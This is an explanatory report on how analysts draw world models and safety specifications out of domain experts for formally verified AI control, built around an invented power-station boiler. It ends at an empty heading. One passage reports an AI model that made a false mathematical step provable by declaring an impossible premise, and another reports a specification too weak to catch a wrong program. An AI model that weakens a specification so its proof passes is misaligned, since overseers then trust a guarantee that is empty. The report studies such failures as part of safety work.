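# Eliciting world models and safety specifications from domain experts

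## What a formal safety guarantee needs from a domain expert

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a computer program or an automatic controller, meets a stated specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the situations that testers try, a proof covers every situation that a mathematical description of the system allows. Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this kind before an AI system takes control of a power grid or a chemical plant. Somebody must first write down exactly how the grid or plant behaves and which outcomes are acceptable. Domain experts, such as grid operators and plant engineers, have this knowledge but usually have no training in formal logic. Analysts with that training help them write or check the formal statements.

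Elicitation means drawing out what people know and want, including what they would not think to say. A requirement is a statement of what the expert wants, in ordinary language. Formalisation means rewriting a requirement in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Software developers faced the same difficulties decades ago, before they came up in AI, and many of the concepts come from requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out, recording, checking and maintaining what a system must do.

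### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach combines three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the controlled system and its surroundings can behave.
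- The safety specification is a formal statement of which states or behaviours of the world are acceptable.
- The verifier produces the guarantee. Ideally this is a proof that the AI system meets the specification. Failing that, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The formal version of the definition starts from a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A policy π, which is the AI system seen as a decision-maker, chooses its next action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model is then a function

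m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

For each state and action, the world model m returns a set of probability distributions over the policy's next observation and the next state. The safety specification ψ assigns each pair of policy π and world model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing unacceptable happens. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permissible range.

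Because m returns a set of distributions and not just one, the expert doesn't have to invent numbers. An engineer may know that a pump can fail without knowing how often. The world model can include both the pump working and the pump failing, with no failure rate attached, and the proof must then hold in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The model lists the ways a person might act, and the verifier checks the specification against each. Covering every listed possibility makes the proof harder. If the list is too broad, there may be no proof, because no controller is safe in every case.

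Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between a controller's inputs and outputs, such as "this reading leads to that command", but harm happens in the plant being controlled. With a world model, the resulting guarantee is about that model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show with a small calculation how error in the model weakens it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand, even a flawless proof gives a lower bound of only about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000.

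Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to the charge that their approach is especially weak because the world is too complicated to model well enough. They accept that a particular model can still be wrong, so they recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to bring the plant to a safe state. They also think that models engineers build by hand, where feasible, are likely to give the best understanding of their assumptions. Engineers have built such models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars.

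The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind with £59 million through a programme described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024, ends in late 2027, and originally aimed to demonstrate AI in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. Because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, the programme now concentrates on open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified models and software. These tools include interfaces for the people who must steer and audit that work. According to Ammann, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions as proof scales up. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million. Industrial process control remains a possible later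 application.

### An illustrative boiler

This example uses an invented power-station boiler with illustrative numbers. Its burners heat water inside steel tubes. Steam and water rise into a drum, a closed vessel near the top, where the steam leaves for the turbine and the water returns to the tubes. Pumps add water to replace what leaves as steam. The water also protects the tubes by carrying heat away from the steel.

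Operators measure the water level in the drum from its normal position, which they call 0 mm. A low-level alarm sounds at −250 mm. If the water falls to −400 mm, the tubes overheat. An AI system is to take over the controls, and an analyst asks the plant's engineer what it must get right. The engineer says: "Don't let the drum run dry. If the level gets low, trip the burners quickly." (To trip the burners is to cut off their fuel.)

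The engineer's answer mixes two kinds of statement that a proof needs to distinguish. "Don't let the drum run dry" is a requirement about the water, and it applies whether a person or a controller runs the boiler. It is the beginning of a safety specification. "Trip the burners quickly" is a control rule, which states what the controller must do. The engineer hasn't said why tripping the burners would keep water in the drum. The fire turns the water to steam, so cutting the fuel slows the loss. Without this fact, the two statements have no logical connection, but it is too obvious to the engineer to mention, and another boiler engineer wouldn't notice it was missing. It is tacit knowledge, which experts use but do not state unless something prompts them.

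### The relation between the parts

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how such statements fit together in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave sums up its message about requirements by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters to them. Bennaceur, Tun and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements Engineering*, a handbook chapter, state the central relation as

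S, D ⊨ R,

where S now stands for a specification, D for properties of the domain and R for requirements. The symbol ⊨ means that R is true in every situation in which S and D are both true. Unluckily for anyone who reads both literatures, "specification" means something different in each. Zave and Jackson use the word for what the machine must do, while Dalrymple and colleagues use it for what must be true of the world.

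| Zave and Jackson's term | Equivalent for guaranteed safe AI | In the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Domain properties (D) | World model | How water, fire, pumps and gauges behave |
| Specification (S) | Control rule | When the controller cuts the fuel, and how fast |
| Requirement (R) | Safety specification | Which water levels are acceptable |

In the terms of the middle column, the relation becomes:

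**world model + control rule ⊨ safety specification.**

A learned controller may not follow any written rule. In that case, the verifier has to check the policy itself against the world model, and the policy replaces the control rule in the relation.

Zave and Jackson use two terms from grammar to keep the parts separate. As the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page summarises them, an indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and an optative statement describes it as people would like it to be because of the machine. The world model is indicative, while the control rule and the safety specification are optative. Van Lamsweerde notes in *From Worlds to Machines* that people can therefore negotiate or weaken an optative statement but not an indicative one. For example, the boiler's owners may decide to trip the burners earlier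 or later, but they cannot choose the temperature at which steel softens.

A control rule may refer only to what the controller can sense and act on, so the world model must connect those things to the outcome the rule is meant to secure. Jackson and Zave (1995) illustrate this in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The software can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect a visitor entering or make anybody pay. However, nobody enters without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. Given these two facts about the turnstile, a rule about when to lock and unlock it is enough to ensure that entries never exceed payments.

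The boiler has the same gap. Its controller reads a level gauge and operates a fuel valve, but has no direct access to the water or the steel. The world model must therefore establish that the gauge follows the water level, that closing the valve puts out the fire, and that the level then stops falling before −400 mm. The alarm level is 150 mm above the level at which damage occurs. The engineer and the analyst must therefore base the time limit for "quickly" on how fast this boiler can lose those 150 mm, rather than choose it by feel.

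### Verification and validation

Everything so far concerns verification, which is proving that a system meets its specification relative to a world model. Validation is checking that the specification and the world model match the expert's intent and the real system. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, divides each into two questions. The verification questions are whether the program satisfies its specification (here, the control rule), and whether that specification satisfies the requirements if the domain properties hold. The validation questions are whether the developers found and understood all the relevant requirements, and whether they did the same for the domain properties. A computer could in principle answer both verification questions if the statements were precise enough. Easterbrook regards the validation questions as always subjective,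 since two competent people may disagree about what is true of the world or what the customer really needs.

His example, taken from Jackson, is the control of reverse thrust on an airliner. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", but wheel sensors send pulses when the wheels turn, so the designers enable reverse thrust if and only if there are pulses. They rely on pulses occurring exactly when the wheels turn, and on the wheels turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The requirement follows by substitution, and a proof checker would accept the argument.

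The second fact is false. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw, and the reverse thrust would not engage. The aircraft overran the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed, and van Lamsweerde says only that a wrong domain property might have been the cause. Whatever caused the crash, more verification would not have found the error, because the derivation was correct. Finding it required someone who knew how wheels behave on standing water and was in a position to object.

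This is why validation needs the domain expert in a way that verification does not. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, likewise finds that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge. Zave and Jackson included validation in their test of when requirements engineering is finished. Of the five criteria that Bennaceur and colleagues list, two require stakeholders to have validated every requirement and every domain property, and another requires the proof itself.

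The remaining two requirements are easier to overlook. The control rule must not constrain the environment or refer to the future. "Cut the fuel one minute before the tubes overheat" fails because the controller cannot observe the future. The control rule must also be consistent with the world model, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion. If a world model contained both "the gauge is always accurate" and "the gauge sometimes sticks", a verifier could prove any safety specification from it, including a false one.

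### "Always" and "eventually within"

Both of the engineer's sentences involve time, which is awkward to express in ordinary logic. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, adds operators for this. Safety specifications rely heavily on two of them.

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, gives "never let voltage drop below X level" as a typical safety requirement from a grid operator. In temporal logic, this becomes "always (voltage ≥ X)". "Always" means that the condition holds at a given moment and at every later one, so even an instant below X in that period makes the statement false.

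"Eventually within d seconds, q" is true at time t if q holds at some moment between t and t + d. Designers usually put it inside an "always" to describe a response that must follow every occurrence of some event. A rule for a lift might read: always (if someone presses the emergency stop, then eventually within 2 seconds the motor is off). If a passenger presses the button at 10.0 seconds, the rule holds if the motor stops at 11.4 but fails if it stops at 12.5. The time limit makes the rule useful, because a plain "eventually" would allow any delay, and no observation of finite length could show that the rule had failed.

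The operators mean only what their definitions state, so a motor that stops at 11.4 seconds and starts again at 11.6 also satisfies the lift rule, though no lift engineer would accept it. Specifications can also include probabilities. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

### What the engineer has to supply

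For the safety specification, the boiler's engineer must decide what "dry" means. Damage begins at −400 mm, long before the drum is empty, and a cautious engineer may want a somewhat higher limit. The analyst also needs to know whether the limit applies during start-up and maintenance, and which other harms to include, such as water rising so high that it passes into the turbine. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the acceptable level of risk to collective deliberation, and an engineer's technical knowledge gives no special authority over how much risk the plant's neighbours should bear.

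The world model requires the most information from the expert. It must cover the normal behaviour of the water, the fire and the pumps, how each can fail, what the operators may do in the meantime, and the conditions under which the description stops being reliable. Relevant facts can involve equipment that seems unrelated to the problem. In van Lamsweerde's example, a car releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. Starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the car may release the brake when the driver intends to stay put. A handbrake specialist might well not think to mention the air conditioning, and an analyst who knows only about handbrakes has no reason to ask about it.

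For the control rule, the engineer has to specify which signals the controller can read, which valves it can move, which reading counts as "low", and how long the equipment takes to respond. The alarm point of −250 mm is an obvious candidate, but the engineer's sentence does not define "low".

The engineer does not need to write proofs for the verifier, but may need to judge what its failures mean. When a proof does not go through, many verification tools return a counterexample, which is a course of events that breaks the formal statement. For example, the level falls, the gauge sticks at −200 mm, the burners stay lit and the water passes −400 mm. Only someone who knows the plant can tell whether its gauges stick like that. If they do, the control rule is unsafe as it stands. The engineer may also point out that a second gauge, which the analyst did not know about, would have caught the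 fault.

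## Why specification limits the work more as proof gets cheaper

Formal verification used to cost too much for almost any project. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), whose verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this. He argued that a model's mistakes in writing proofs do little harm because a proof checker, a small trusted program, rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

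In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude finished the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days and writing 13 million lines (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

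As proof gets faster, everything else takes up a larger share of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 days to write the world model and safety specification and 900 days to prove that the system meets them. If proof becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 1,000 days to 109, and modelling and specification account for 92% of it. Even if proof took no time, the project would be only nine days shorter. Specification hasn't become harder in this example, and it may have become easier. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification, but he thinks writing one is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

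### What the new proofs cover

All 123 libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google fuzz-testing project in which small test programs feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. They cover 239 entry points, the places where the test programs call the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that on any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The guarantee is relative to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

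Anthropic and Theorem chose to prove these properties, but they did not have to work out what the libraries' users wanted. Fuzz tests already look for crashes and memory errors, and an assertion is a condition that a programmer has already formalised by writing it into the code. The properties are useful against attackers but weak, because an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy them.

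The proof of seL4 establishes much more, namely that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that the kernel took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. It is therefore misleading to compare 20 person-years with 123 libraries as if both efforts had achieved the same thing. Proof clearly takes much less work than it used to, but this comparison doesn't measure how much less.

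Fermat's Last Theorem is an even clearer case of a ready-made statement. Its proof is 13 million lines long, but the theorem itself fits on one line and has hardly changed since about 1637. Nobody has written a comparable statement for the boiler in the example.

### Why ARIA moved its money

Making proofs easier to produce also changes what people have to trust. Nobody needs to read 180 million lines if a proof checker has accepted them, but people still have to trust the checker, which is small, and the world model and specification, which the checker takes as given. This is why ARIA says trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. This would matter even if specifications took no time to write, because the checker won't catch an error in one.

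ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop machine-learning capabilities for its Safeguarded AI programme, but it cancelled the competition late in 2025. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities he had meant to fund to arrive "by default", and thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. Separately, it shifted its wider aim towards making society more resilient because it had come to think international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI was less likely.

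The tooling includes software to help people state their goals and assumptions, even when the knowledge is tacit or split among several parties. It also includes auditing software that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. However, the same budget heading covers new modelling languages and databases for proofs, so only part of the £18 million is for work with experts. ARIA's decision is good evidence that a well-informed funder stopped seeing machine learning as the scarce input, but weaker evidence that domain experts are the scarce input now.

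### Nothing checks a specification except the person who wants it

A better argument for that conclusion comes from software. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Its example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping a single 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A verifier can prove a program correct under either reading, but it cannot determine which one the user meant.

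A model can attempt a proof a thousand times, and the checker will pick out any attempt that works. More computing power doesn't help with specifications in the same way because, Lahiri argues, only the user can judge whether a specification is right. The best available substitutes for that judgment are partial. Lahiri proposes two measures that use examples of correct inputs and outputs. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct examples, and complete to the extent that it rejects examples whose outputs have been altered to make them wrong.

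These measures revealed errors that people had missed. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. It did not require the result to include every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. The boiler's specification could easily have the same fault. For example, a controller that never trips the burners would satisfy the sensible-sounding requirement "Whenever the controller trips the burners, the water is low".

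The user can also answer questions about examples without reading any formal notation. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a given output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used self-contained benchmark problems. Lahiri lists side effects, concurrency and complex dependencies among the things that such methods do not yet handle, and a power station has all three. The measures also need somebody to supply correct examples.

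### Dickson's objection and Ammann's replies

Some critics accept that specification is the hard part and conclude that the whole approach will fail. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, starts from the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

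Dickson grants that AI will help prove theorems, but he argues that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, where he saw little evidence that AI could help much. An AI at the level of a human expert would only add experts to fields such as physics and biology, where experts have already spent millions of hours without producing the models that such proofs need. He therefore expects major help only from an AI far beyond human ability, and by then the dangers the proofs were meant to prevent would already have arrived.

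Ammann answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), before she became ARIA's programme director. Her first reply is that a model can be correct without being exact. She suggests, for example, that we could show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. It would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

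This reply is weak for the virus. Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such modelling is "wildly past the state of the art". The reply works much better for the boiler. Suppose the engineer is sure that the water level never falls faster than 10 mm per second (an illustrative figure). The water then takes at least 15 seconds to fall the 150 mm between the alarm and the damage, so a controller that always stops the fall within that time is safe, whatever the exact rate. A more cautious engineer might say 50 mm per second. That leaves three seconds, which may be less than the fuel valve needs to close, in which case the controller can't be proved safe. AI progress since 2025 helps with part of this, because a cautious model has more cases to cover and a verifier can now check more of them. But somebody still has to know that no burst tube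 could empty the drum faster than the stated bound.

Her second reply is that a safety specification need not capture everything people mean by "safe" and can list the states that a particular system must not enter. She also describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier looks just a couple of steps ahead and shows only that the advanced controller keeps the plant in a state from which the backup can recover it. If the next steps would take the plant outside those recoverable states, the backup takes over.

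This reply has held up well, and the 123 libraries are a good example of how valuable a narrow property can be. Its weakness is that somebody must choose the properties, and AI progress does little to change that. A controller could keep the boiler's water above −400 mm by overfilling the drum and sending water into the turbine. A commenter on Dickson's post makes a similar argument about software, that a programmer can prove that a program does what it should, but not that its innocent-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. For a boiler, the list of possible harms is at least short enough for experienced people to try to write.

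Ammann's third reply was that she expected AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, propose edits and generate counterexamples chosen to surprise the human author. For software, this has mostly happened. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe how Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to formalise one of the company's software toolkits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Dickson was right that AI would help with proof first, but AI did not need to be superintelligent to help with modelling.

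A wrong model does little harm in bug finding, though, because a programmer looks at the code, sees no bug and moves on. When the model behind a safety guarantee is wrong, the guarantee fails without alerting anyone. The successes so far also concern software and mathematics, where what the AI has to model is already written down. For physical plants, Dickson's doubts remain largely untested, although Ammann never claimed that the approach suits every domain. She recommends it where the science is solid and the dynamics are not chaotic, as in electrical grids, and rules it out for chatbots.

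### Whether AI could write the specification itself

A sufficiently capable AI might make the domain expert unnecessary. It could read the boiler's manuals, control code, maintenance records and accident reports, and might well know more boiler engineering than any one engineer. Lahiri points out that the models that write code can also write specifications. If the bottleneck is only a shortage of people who know both boilers and logic, AI could remove it.

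AI-drafted models today often describe the textbook version of a system instead of the system itself. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the model from the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying method. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can also succeed by weakening the specification. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI model had to formalise the false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false step became provable.

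Better models will make fewer such mistakes, so these failures are weak evidence that people will always be needed. The case is stronger for a few decisions, such as how much risk to accept. If the controller trips the burners at the first sign of low water, the tubes are safer but the town loses power more often. An AI can estimate both effects, but it has no more authority than the engineer to decide who should bear them. Similarly, when a request can be read two ways, the person who made it, or somebody with authority to decide in their place, has to choose which reading to use.

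Facts about the plant are different because they can come from sources other than people. An AI with ten years of sensor records might discover that a gauge sticks before any engineer mentions it. People still have to decide whether to accept the model as good enough to run a boiler on. Ammann argues against fully automating world modelling, since people would then be exposed to the AI's mistakes and to any deliberate deception. A proof checker offers no protection against either if the same system writes the model, the specification and the proof.

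### Time, review and expression

The claim that people are the bottleneck runs together three shortages, and AI affects each of them differently.

Experts have little time to answer questions because they have other work to do, such as running a boiler. AI reduces the hours analysts spend writing far more than the hours experts spend answering. The most promising way to save experts' time is to ask only the questions that matter, as TiCoder does when it asks about inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. Lahiri warns that this takes a lot of computation for large systems because it requires generating and comparing many plausible versions.

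As AI increases the amount of writing to review, the ability to review it becomes scarcer. A group of agents can produce a world model overnight that would take an engineer weeks to read, in a notation the engineer may not know. Training in the notation is not enough either, since expert reviewers rated the empty-list specification "strong". ARIA hopes that better interfaces will let a small team audit the work of many agents, but its programme has not yet shown this.

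Expressing constraints is partly a matter of notation, and AI helps most directly with that part by turning an engineer's sentence into a formula. It can also fill in general knowledge that the engineer left out, such as that cutting the fuel slows the loss of water. But suppose the operators of this boiler tap one of the gauges whenever it sticks, and nobody has ever logged it. However good the AI is, that fact will be missing from the world model unless somebody asks the operators the right question.

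## Choosing whom to ask and drawing out what they know

Operators who tap a sticking gauge can describe how it sticks. They may not know at what water level the tubes overheat, and they have no right to decide alone how much danger the plant's neighbours should accept. An analyst therefore has to match questions to people. For the illustrative boiler, the match might look like this:

| Question | Whom to ask | Reason |
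|---|---|---|
| What does the water level do when demand for power changes? | Operators | They watch it on every shift |
| At what water level do the tubes overheat? | Designers | They chose the steel and calculated its limits |
| How long does the fuel valve take to close? | Maintenance staff | They test it and know how it has aged |
| How unlikely must an accident be? | Regulator, workers and neighbours | They bear the risk or answer to those who do |

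Job titles are only a rough guide to what people know. After 20 years of repairs, a boiler may no longer match its original design, so its designers and operators may give different closing times for the same valve. Seniority can mislead too, since a manager who last worked a night shift ten years ago may know less about the alarms than a junior operator. It helps to end each interview by asking who would know more about the subject and who would disagree with the answers given.

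Some requirements also affect people whom nobody thought to consult. In *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026), a method for writing requirements that involve monitoring people, the analyst must end every requirement with a list of the people it concerns. In one example, a factory tracks workers by GPS in dangerous areas. The worker doesn't want the system to identify anyone, the manager wants to find out who was accountable after an accident, and the product owner wants to keep workers healthy. Software then scores each pair of values from 0 to 1 for potential conflict. The worker's and manager's values score 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores, and the manager's and product owner's score about 0.27. Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline and use it only to decide which conflicts to discuss first. The list is probably more useful than the score, because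 the software can't score conflicts involving people missing from the list.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts an observation by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis, that people's acceptance of a risk is inseparable from how they perceive and evaluate it. A probability that seems negligible to a boiler's engineer may be unacceptable to a family next door, even if both calculate it correctly. The paper also argues that society has never agreed on a risk tolerance for AI and that, in the absence of agreement, promoters of AI have used arms-race reasoning that lowers safety thresholds. A boiler is an easier case because regulators already set limits for industrial plant, and an AI controller can start from those.

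In October 2024, ARIA issued a £3.4 million call for research that covered acceptable risk. The call included requests for ways to let diverse groups deliberate over safety specifications, and for bargaining methods for when their differences are irreconcilable. ARIA chose six teams, two of which work most directly on these problems. Markus Brill's team studies how to combine people's safety preferences mathematically. Aviv Ovadya's team, at the AI & Democracy Foundation, designs deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications, according to the foundation's page *Adoption*.

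ARIA also wants to adapt the societal risk curve, which is common in nuclear energy and aviation. The curve shows how often people will tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number. For example, using invented figures, the public might tolerate an accident that kills one or more people once every 10,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once every 10 million years. The larger accident has to be 1,000 times rarer although it kills only 100 times as many people, so this curve reflects a special aversion to disasters. An engineer can calculate whether the boiler lies below the curve, but the public or its representatives should decide where to draw it.

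### When the parties disagree

Disagreements about facts call for investigation, and a vote can make them worse. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that naive ways of combining people's judgments can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose three people at the boiler vote on three statements:

| | The gauge can stick | If it sticks, the water can pass −400 mm unnoticed | The water can pass −400 mm unnoticed |
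|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer | Yes | No | No |
| Maintenance engineer | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each person is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself. If the analyst put the majority's answers into the world model, a verifier could prove anything from them. It is better to test the gauge or, if nobody can, to let the model include both possibilities. (Numerical estimates are different, and analysts have methods for combining them when they build the world model.)

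No test can settle how much risk people should accept. In the ARIA-funded paper *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) consider how a group might decide which options to permit when each person has ranked the options and marked which ones they find acceptable. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately harms a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

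A simple majority vote deals only with the first ground. For the second, Dong and colleagues give every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than one minus the group's share of the population. Suppose a quarter of the residents live beside the boiler and there are ten ways to run it. These residents can block an option they all find unacceptable if they all prefer at least eight of the others. If they all rank the options the same way, they can block the two they like least, provided they all find both unacceptable.

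Majority voting and the veto rule each have a fault that the other avoids. Dong and colleagues built 60 test cases from a survey of 301 people about who should receive donated kidneys. In 37 of them, majority voting allowed an option that a minority was entitled to block under the veto rule. In all 60, the veto rule allowed an option that lacked majority support. A third rule, which measures a group's blocking power against the number of people who approve the option, avoided both faults in all five datasets tested. This is encouraging, but the datasets came from elections, ethical questions and computer simulation, and none concerned an industrial plant. The analysis also assumes that people answer truthfully, and a power company with money at stake may not.

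Many of the people who must approve a system will not rank options and will only say yes or no. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) show in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* that yes-or-no answers can be enough. Their algorithm proposes options, collects the answers, and either finds an option that everybody accepts or proves that none exists. If none exists, the developers know they should change the design instead of continuing to look for a compromise.

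The options can include random mixtures. In an example from *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026), a cautious chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests, while a permissive one has rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer allows at most 10% refusals. Neither chatbot meets both limits, but randomly sending 55% of conversations to the cautious one and the rest to the permissive one meets both, with rates of 0.46% and 9.6%. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, no mixture satisfies everyone, because the cap requires sending at least 75% of conversations to the cautious chatbot and the customer's limit allows only about 58%.

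For such cases, Teh and Goldberg choose the mixture that violates the limits least overall. A parameter determines how heavily the largest violation counts, so whoever sets it is again deciding whose objection matters most. The method suits limits on average rates, but not a rule such as "the water never falls below −400 mm", because letting the water fall lower on even one day in ten breaks the rule. If the regulator and the grid operator cannot agree on when the boiler should trip, fitting a second gauge is likely to help more than alternating between their preferred settings. If no redesign satisfies both, somebody with legal authority has to decide, and the analyst should record who decided and why.

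### Why experts leave things out

Even the right person will give the analyst incomplete answers. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos note in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* that people often cannot describe their own tasks, leave important information unstated, or are unwilling to cooperate.

Some tacit knowledge is a skill that the expert has never put into words. An experienced operator may hear that a pump is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound. Other tacit knowledge is easy to state but seems too obvious to mention, such as the effect of cutting a boiler's fuel. People in the same trade leave such things out to save time. An analyst who knows little about boilers has an advantage here, because naive questions make the engineer explain what a colleague would take for granted.

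Exceptions are harder to elicit because people tend to remember them as events. An engineer asked whether the gauge is accurate thinks of an ordinary day and says yes, and remembers the night it misled everyone only when something brings that night to mind. People also tend to say "always" when they mean "nearly always", so an engineer can honestly say that the gauge always follows the water. But "always" in temporal logic allows no exceptions, so an analyst who copies the word into the world model turns a fair description into a false statement.

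Experts also tend to state a control rule instead of the harm it prevents. Procedures and training tell operators to trip the burners, and the reason may have been settled before any of them joined. If the analyst takes the rule as the safety specification, a controller could obey it while the tubes overheat, for example because of a leaking fuel valve. The specification would also forbid better responses, such as pumping in more water earlier. The remedy is to keep asking why until the answer describes harm to the plant or to people. A useful test is whether the engineer would mind if the burners stayed lit, provided the water never came near −400 mm. An engineer who wouldn't mind has stated a control rule, but an objection probably means the engineer has another harm in mind, which the analyst needs to hear about.

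Some experts withhold what they know because they fear being blamed. An operator who has been silencing a troublesome alarm won't say so in front of a manager who is looking for someone to hold accountable. The analyst may learn more by interviewing operators separately and agreeing beforehand not to pass on names.

### Interviews, observation, incidents and sorting

Interviews are good for finding out what people want and why. In a structured interview the analyst works through prepared questions, while in an unstructured one the expert leads the conversation. In both, experts tend to describe how the job is supposed to be done rather than how it is actually done, because they are away from the controls.

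Watching people at work reveals habits they no longer notice. An analyst who sits in the control room for a shift may see an operator tap a gauge and can immediately ask why. The analyst can also have operators think aloud as they work, a technique called protocol analysis, though talking may change how they do the task. The main weakness of observation is that dangerous events are rare, so a week of shifts may include none.

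An analyst can draw out what an operator knows by going through a past incident, such as an alarm, with them minute by minute, asking what the operator saw, expected and nearly did. They should have the plant's records in front of them, because people remember the sequence of events as tidier than it was, and hindsight makes the cause look obvious. A walkthrough covers only events that have happened, so the analyst must also ask what would have followed if, say, the backup pump had been out of service too.

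Structured tasks help when experts make distinctions they don't explain. In card sorting, the analyst might write 30 past alarms on cards and ask an operator to put them in piles. If two low-level alarms with identical readings end up in different piles, the operator is using information that the readings don't contain. Sorting cannot reveal alarms that are missing from the cards. In laddering, the analyst asks a chain of questions and arranges the answers as a hierarchy, for example from an action up to the harm it prevents.

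### What the reviews of elicitation techniques found

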